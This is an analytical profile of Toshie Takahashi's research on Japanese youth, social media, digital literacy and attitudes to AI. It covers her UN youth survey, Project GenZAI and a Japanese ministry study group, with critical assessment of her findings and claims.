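Facebook was tiring in a different way. Users posted photographs to look active and popular, which Takahashi calls "impression management", after the sociologist Erving Goffman. Hikari, an 18-year-old student, used the site to show that she was living life to the full, then felt jealous and depressed when she saw everyone else doing the same. She appears in *Social Media and Global Uchi* (Takahashi, 2013), which also reports that young people disliked commenting openly under their real names and preferred private messages or closed groups. Thomson and Ito had predicted that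 Japanese users would become less open on Facebook as more of their Japanese friends joined.

### A global uchi

Mika also used stickers with two foreign friends, a Syrian in Japan and a Thai in Thailand. She wrote to them in Japanese, which neither knew well, and found that stickers helped them understand each other better than email or other social media did. Takahashi asked whether they might interpret the pictures differently. Mika said no, because she chose only simple ones, like a smile or an angry face. She sent her Japanese friends very different stickers.

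Takahashi describes how a "global uchi", a close group that crosses borders, can form. People first find a way to communicate without much shared language. They then communicate often enough that someone far away becomes part of their daily life, much as frequent meetings turn neighbours or colleagues into insiders. Eventually they may trust each other and feel responsible for one another. Such a group may be very small, she writes, but irreplaceable to its members.

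In *Alone Together* (2011), the American scholar Sherry Turkle worried about digital friendships that people played out with "emoticon emotions". Takahashi replies that young people like Mika communicate rather than merely connect, and that pictures help them form emotional bonds they couldn't easily have formed in words.

Mika's case addresses only part of Turkle's worry. It is good evidence that stickers can start a conversation between people who would otherwise struggle to have one. But Mika avoided misunderstanding by keeping to the simplest feelings, and she couldn't have expected the joke about Gollum to work with her Thai friend. Takahashi's definition of a global uchi also requires much more than frequent messages. To judge whether Mika's friendships met it, we would want to hear from the friends and learn what they did for each other when something went wrong. The Syrian friend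 is a weaker example than the Thai one, since that friend also lived in Japan and could meet Mika in person.

### Digital natives

Marc Prensky, an American writer on education, coined the term "digital natives" in 2001 and called their elders "digital immigrants". Takahashi used the term in the titles of several projects, beginning with a survey of Japanese university students in 2007 and 2008, but she objects to what people often infer from it. Adults tend either to celebrate young people as creative or to fear for them as easy targets. Takahashi describes talk of digital natives as "a complex combination of hope and fear" in her 2016 essay *Creating the Self in the Digital Age*.

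In *What Digital Tattoos for Your Child?* (2015), Takahashi told parents that young people have to learn digital literacy like anyone else, and that they do so by making mistakes. A "digital tattoo" is information that can never be removed from the internet. In her three-country study, some "digital natives" lacked basic knowledge about this and about privacy. Only a few of the Americans properly understood that a photograph they had posted could become permanent. Some American children and working-class British teenagers had exposed their phone numbers because they didn't know how to change their privacy settings.

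Digital natives are not a single generation either. A University of Tokyo researcher divided Japan's digital natives into several generations, partly because people who first used Mixi at university used the internet differently from those who first used it at work. Digital natives also differ by income and place. Takahashi contributed a chapter on Japan's "thumb culture", the habit of typing quickly on a phone, to a 2011 collection on digital natives. Nishant Shah (2012), an Indian researcher, reviewed the collection in *Deconstructing digital natives*. He welcomed her refusal simply to celebrate thumb culture and noted that hers was the only chapter on an Asian country, but complained that the book as a whole still dealt with rich places where people take a good connection for granted. Takahashi's comparison of Japan, Britain and the United States also deals with such places.

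In 2014 Takahashi surveyed people aged 11 to 23 in Japan using questions from Livingstone's EU Kids Online project, which began in 2006. She also conducted her own interviews, and reported the results to the project's leaders in London. According to Waseda University, she advised Livingstone the next year on updating the questions for social media, and translated and tested the new ones. By then researchers in 33 countries were taking part in the Kids Online surveys.

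In 2016 she joined Global Kids Online, which extended the work beyond Europe. She translated the full questionnaire and did fieldwork with high school students in Tokyo. Researchers can use the standard questions to compare countries numerically, which they could not do with Takahashi's interviews. But Tokyo high school students do not represent all children in Japan, so her main contribution was probably making the questionnaire work in Japanese.

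### Digital wisdom

Shinyosha published Takahashi's first book in Japanese in October 2016. Its title translates as "Towards the age of digital wisdom: Young people and their engagement with digital media". The title suggests a change of emphasis from what young people are supposedly born with to what they could acquire.

In Takahashi's research from this period, young people engage with media partly to create themselves, and the same act can help or harm them. A teenager who posts a video may find friends or attract abuse from strangers. Her 2016 essay therefore describes identity as something young people form by balancing opportunities against risks. Keeping them offline would remove both, and her 2012 report had called instead for a new kind of digital literacy education to help them get the most out of constant connection and come to less harm.

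Takahashi announced the book's 2017 award in a blog post, *Winning the first prize for the Telecommunication social science award*.

Prensky had already used the phrase "digital wisdom" in the 2011 collection that included Takahashi's chapter. He was ready to drop the contrast between natives and immigrants, which he said he had meant as a metaphor. As Shah recounts, Prensky now argued that the world was becoming too complex for the unaided human brain, and that people would become wiser by using technology to foresee consequences they would otherwise miss. Shah thought this merely replaced that division with one between the "digitally wise" and the "digitally dumb".

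Takahashi seems to use "digital wisdom" to mean something closer to ordinary good judgment than Prensky does. For Prensky, the wise person uses digital tools to think better. Takahashi's interviewees needed to know how to handle the tools themselves, including when to block someone or close an account. Someone could be wise in Prensky's sense and still post a photograph that gets a friend expelled. Takahashi carried the phrase into her work on artificial intelligence with a keynote speech in Tokyo in September 2017, "Digital Wisdom: Towards the AI Society".

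## Human-first innovation: research on AI with Cambridge and the United Nations

When Takahashi turned to AI and robots around 2016, she continued to study how people, mainly the young, engage with technology in daily life. She also added a principle she calls "human-first innovation", under which the development of technology should start from human dignity and happiness instead of from what engineers can build.

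### Asking teenagers about robots

In *Youth and AI*, Takahashi (2018) writes that she questioned 200 Japanese high school students about AI and robots in 2016. Waseda University lists a survey of 203 people aged 14 to 19 under 2017. These are probably the same survey, and 2017 fits better because Takahashi based some of the questions on a March 2017 symposium.

She designed the first part of the questionnaire with Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist known for androids that look like real people. They asked how readily young people would adapt to holograms, virtual reality, robots and other new technologies. Most seemed open to them, but only 20% supported putting a chip in the brain or fitting artificial legs to improve a person's abilities. Another part, which also covered Italy and Australia, was about whether robots should work in each of eleven sectors. The Japanese respondents accepted robots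 in most of them, but 45% preferred a human for healthcare, 40% for the care of children, elderly and disabled people, and 25% for education.

About 90% of respondents thought that humans should discuss the decisions AI and robots make. About 70% wanted to consider the use and regulation of AI with people around the world, and about half wanted to create a world where they coexist with robots. Takahashi sees "empowerment" in these answers, which contrast with those of her Tokyo families, who had found public participation frightening or pointless. But answering a survey question is much easier than writing to a newspaper, and young people gain power over AI only if somebody listens to them.

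### Stories about machines

Takahashi was the local organiser of the symposium, "AI for Social Good", which took place at Waseda. The Digital Asia Hub ran it with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and the other partners included the communications ministry and the telecommunications company NTT. In September 2018, the month she began her visit to CFI, she organised another meeting at Waseda with Cambridge, "Global AI Narratives", to prepare a proposal for the UN's "AI for Good" summit.

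AI narratives are the fictional and non-fictional stories through which a society imagines intelligent machines, and they may affect how people receive real ones. Someone who grew up with murderous robots on screen might be warier of a robot nurse than someone who grew up with friendly ones. The subject suited Takahashi, who had long complained that scholars treated Western cases as universal. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's 35-minute podcast *Beth Singler in conversation with Toshie Takahashi* (2020) dates from after her visit.

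In 2020 she also interviewed 40 Japanese people aged 15 to 25, half of them women, about AI and the future of work. According to Waseda University, she concluded that her earlier idea of self-creation would be the key to a "human-centred AI society". She planned to follow the interviews with an international survey.

### The United Nations study

*A Future with AI* (Hogenhout and Takahashi, 2022) reports a small survey of young people. Lambert Hogenhout, Takahashi's co-author, was the UN's chief of data, analytics and emerging technologies. Between January and March 2022, 254 people aged 10 to 24 from 36 countries answered an online questionnaire. They also sent in 47 essays about AI in 2050.

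Of the respondents, 93.2% saw AI as positive and 68% said they trusted it, although 76% did not understand how it works. Hogenhout and Takahashi found this combination surprising. It is less surprising given that many people trust aeroplanes without understanding them. The statement "I trust AI" also did not specify what AI was to be trusted with, and respondents were much more cautious about particular tasks.

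| Task | AI by itself | AI and a human | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 53.9% | 38.6% | 7.5% |
| Factory work | 40.4% | 55.5% | 4.1% |
| Driving cars | 18.6% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| Surgery | 7.1% | 65.1% | 27.8% |
| Education | 6.2% | 57.7% | 36.1% |
| Art and culture | 2.5% | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Care of elderly people | 2.9% | 34.6% | 62.5% |
| Political decisions | 4.6% | 29.5% | 66.0% |
| Childcare | 2.1% | 19.6% | 78.3% |

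Respondents could also choose things that AI should never be allowed to do. The most common choices were killing people (89.6%), having the same rights as humans (64%) and creating new AI that is even more powerful (55%). Only 40% would forbid AI to care for elderly people, although 62.5% wanted no AI in that job. Someone can prefer a human carer without wanting to ban AI from the work.

Of the respondents, 76.3% chose the answer that AI's dangers are serious but can be controlled. The other choices were "not so serious", "very serious" and "we must stop using AI now!" Someone who doubted that AI could be controlled, but didn't want to stop using it at once, could only choose "very serious", which doesn't mention control. The 76.3% is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in controlling AI than it looks. The report lists unemployment as the top concern, at 75%, but only about two more respondents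 chose it than chose military use, at 74.3%.

The essays are more specific. Sophia, 16, from Lebanon, was struggling to choose a subject that wouldn't lead to a job robots could do. Chukwudi, 22, from Nigeria, wanted a smart tractor that could cope with the terrain and climate of sub-Saharan Africa. Hussein, 16, also from Lebanon, thought teenagers needed a friend who never tires of them. A minority of respondents, 19.5%, wanted a robot as their best friend.

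Hogenhout and Takahashi acknowledge that the respondents were early adopters, who had internet access and were probably already interested in technology. The survey averaged seven respondents per country, too few to compare countries. Six of the eighteen young people quoted in the report are from Lebanon, and all six are 16 or 17, so some of them may have joined through the same school or teacher.

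The report is also inconsistent about how many respondents were ready for a world in which humans coexist with AI. The summary gives 75%, while the main text gives about 70%, made up of 40.9% who agreed and 28.3% who strongly agreed. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the question cited did not offer "agree" or "strongly agree" as answers. Its most positive answer was "Great!", with a wish to use AI to make one's dreams come true, and the report also gives 28.3% as the share with that wish. The 40.9% may then be those who chose the next answer, that such a world is "OK" and unavoidable, which would mean they accepted it but were hardly looking forward to it. Similarly, the finding that about 80% "interact with AI multiple times a day" comes from a question about how often they see AI around them.

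The participants also adopted a joint statement, which calls for international rules on AI and says that AI should never be allowed to kill people autonomously. The report presents it as the view of all participants, but only 79 of them helped to refine it, and it omits the majority's objection to AI that creates more powerful AI. According to the United Nations' *A Future with AI* (2022), young people then met representatives of Google, Nvidia, Honda and other companies in workshops in November 2022 and produced recommendations for business, governments and the UN. ChatGPT came out the same month, so the survey records what young people thought when the AI they talked to was typically Siri or Alexa, the two examples in the questionnaire.

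### Project GenZAI

Takahashi planned a much larger survey. Project GenZAI's *プロジェクト Gen ZAI* (2021) announced a study of 10,000 young people in eight countries. The name combines "Gen Z" with "AI", and *genzai* is Japanese for "now". The study was to ask people born between 1996 and 2010 about their trust in AI, the design of robots, work, risk and the society they expected in 2050.

One version of the plan for Project GenZAI lists CFI and the Stanford Social Media Lab as partners, and another adds the Berkman Klein Center and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both versions describe planned research and give no results. Waseda University's 2026 entry on Takahashi doesn't report findings from a survey of this size either. The UN study covered the same age range and many of the same themes, so for now it is the best guide to what GenZAI was meant to find out.

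The project is part of Moonshot, a Japanese government programme that funds ambitious research with targets for 2050. According to Waseda University, Takahashi works within AIREC ("AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care"), which began in November 2020. She contributes to its work on ethical, legal and social issues by assessing how far people in different countries accept AI and robots.

### The three pillars

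In 2017 Takahashi was still speaking about digital wisdom, and she had a research grant to study the "smart wisdom" people would need in a society full of AI and robots. Both are qualities for users to acquire. By 2019, when she gave her London talk on human-first innovation, she was also placing responsibility on the people who make the technology.

She explained the idea most fully in her December 2025 interview with Waseda Weekly, where she described three pillars. "Human-first" means using AI for human dignity and happiness, and treating it as a technology for all of humanity rather than for individuals or a single country. "Cross-discipline" means that engineers design an AI society together with scholars in the humanities and social sciences, who understand differences in culture and values. "Self-creation" is the ability to keep reinventing oneself and society as AI changes work.

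A developer who took this seriously would have to give up some profitable products. Takahashi's students often tell her that they have lost three or four hours to short videos and regret it. A human-first company would presumably redesign the app so that they watched less, even if it earned less. For a government, the hardest part is treating AI as a technology for all of humanity. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, Japan's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 links AI to industrial competitiveness and national security and warns that the country "cannot afford to fall behind".

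The principle is vague about what to do when human interests conflict, as they do over care robots. Takahashi has argued that therapeutic robots such as Paro, a furry robot seal, can comfort elderly people without medicine and reduce the cost of care. Yet most respondents to her UN survey wanted no AI in elderly care. If human-first means building what people say they want, AIREC looks hard to justify. Its defenders could answer that respondents under 25 are not the people who need care, and that the alternative to a robot may be no carer at all. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on facts about ageing and labour shortages, because "dignity and happiness" alone would support either side.

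Self-creation also leaves a lot to the individual. In Takahashi's example, a taxi driver facing a world of driverless cars should ask "What do I really want to do?" rather than despair, and with generative AI might become a picture-book author or film director tomorrow. But AI makes it just as easy for everyone else to write picture books, so few drivers are likely to earn a living that way. Takahashi doesn't say who should support them financially in the meantime.

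### The ministry's study group

Takahashi can now pursue such questions as chair of a communications ministry study group, which will consider how people and digital technology should coexist up to about 2050. The ministry acknowledges that technology can constrain people's freedom as well as make life convenient. Waseda University dates her chairmanship to March 2025, but this must be a mistake for 2026. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Study Group on the Relationship Between People and Digital Technologies* (2026) announced the group on 3 March 2026, and its members chose their chair at the first meeting a week later.

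The eleven members of Takahashi's group include professors of law, medicine and engineering and a researcher from the advertising company Hakuhodo, a mix that fits her second pillar. Takahashi applied her first pillar at the group's first meeting, where she said that they should be clear about the kind of society they were aiming for, and then work out which problems technology might solve and which it might create.

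Some of the experts who have addressed Takahashi's group have made forecasts that would leave her taxi driver worse off. At its second meeting, in April, the economist Tomohiro Inoue predicted that AI would take over white-collar work and general-purpose robots would take over manual work, leaving a few very high earners and many people with hardly any work. He thought Japan would need something like a basic income. If he is right, self-creation may still give people a purpose, but it won't replace their wages.

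At the third meeting, in May, speakers questioned putting humans at the centre. According to the minutes of Takahashi's group, the law professor Soichiro Kozuka worried that "human-centred" was losing its basis, because people might believe they had chosen something when AI had manipulated them. Hitachi suggested moving from "human-centred" to "human co-becoming", in which people and AI change together as partners. Hajime Asama, a roboticist at Waseda, thought human-centred ethics had limits because people are partly irrational.

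Kozuka's objection is the most serious of these, because a principle based on what people want is weaker if AI can shape what they want. But manipulation is only a problem if people's own interests matter more than the system's goals, so his objection is also a reason to keep humans first. It does mean that a developer can't prove a product is human-first by showing that users like it.

Asama's subject was "physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. He suggested dividing work between people and robots based on both what machines can do and what humans ought to do, such as taking responsibility and training others. Earlier in 2026, Takahashi had spoken on "Human-First Physical AI Innovation" at an engineering conference in January and on responsible innovation in physical AI at Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering in February. The titles of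 both talks mention lessons from the UN and Moonshot projects, but Waseda University, which lists them, doesn't describe what the talks covered.

For its fourth meeting, in June, the group used "science-fiction prototyping", which means inventing a detailed future to think about present choices. Takahashi's colleague Atsuya Fujimoto, of the Mitsubishi Research Institute, had proposed the method. Members imagined chips in people and bears, umbrella-like shelters that block all signals, and a supplement that helps people forget trauma or bad habits. Takahashi is not on the workshop's attendance list.

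Takahashi's group has not yet made recommendations. In August, officials drew ten issues from the workshop for the group to pursue, including trust in AI, privacy, inequality and the danger that people who depend on AI never learn to think for themselves. The group is to discuss the whole subject in the first year and selected questions in more depth in the second. One expected result is a list of what people can safely leave to technology and what they should do themselves, which would make the idea of human-first innovation much more precise.

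### Dependence, autonomy and bias

Takahashi's own worries in the Waseda Weekly interview are mostly about everyday use of AI. She fears that people may leave too many troubles and decisions to it. They may also get used to instant answers and think less for themselves, which she calls a "decline in autonomy". She also warns that generative AI directly reflects the bias in its training data. This is a simplification, because developers train their models further to change how they answer, which can reduce some biases and add others.

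She sees benefits too, and has heard of people with depression who gained confidence by talking to AI and returned to their daily lives. Such stories show that this can happen, but not how often, or how many people became more isolated instead. She advises people to treat AI as a partner in their work and to practise critical thinking, creativity and empathy.

Some evidence supports her concern about autonomy. The Star's *Over 70 per cent of Japan highschoolers use AI* (2026) reports a survey that asked students how generative AI had changed their thinking. Among high school students, 42.1% noticed no particular change, and more thought their ability had weakened than thought it had strengthened. Among younger pupils, more thought it had strengthened. The survey recorded students' impressions rather than test results, and older students may simply be more self-critical than younger ones.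 Still, the answers suggest that users' age and what they use AI for both matter, and the ministry's group now plans to look at use by age.

### Is Japan more positive about AI than the West?

Takahashi also told Waseda Weekly that people in the West have a surprisingly negative attitude to AI and treat it as something alien, like the Terminator. She said the Japanese are positive overall, probably because of Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who helps a hapless boy, and Astro Boy, a heroic robot child. She also cited the influence of Japan's technological development since the war.

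Recent surveys don't support her. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation examined figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which drew on an Ipsos poll of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan chosen to reflect the population. The Japanese were very pessimistic, much like people in several Western countries and far more so than people elsewhere in Asia, though they had been even more pessimistic in 2022. They also had little confidence that AI would improve their lives or society.

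The foundation suggests that Japan's pessimism about AI comes from a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and lack of experience with AI. Only about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30–55% in the other countries for which the OECD had figures. These explanations are tentative, but they fit the data better than the influence of cartoons does. Doraemon is popular across much of Asia, so its popularity can't explain why Japan is more pessimistic than its neighbours.

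Takahashi's own surveys support her argument only a little. Her Japanese students accepted robots in most jobs, but only about half wanted to create a world where they coexist with robots. The UN respondents were overwhelmingly positive wherever they came from, and too few came from any one country to compare Japan with the West.

A narrower version of her claim may be true. Doraemon and Astro Boy are robots with faces and good intentions, while the adults in the Ipsos poll were asked about AI in general, which many now associate with chatbots and job losses. People could be fond of such robots and still worry about AI. Ryota Kanai, a neurotechnology entrepreneur, told the second meeting of Takahashi's group that Japan is readier than the West to accept and try technologies that extend the self, but this is one expert's impression and concerns brain technology. To test the idea, researchers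 would have to ask people in several countries about both robots and AI, as Project GenZAI planned to do.
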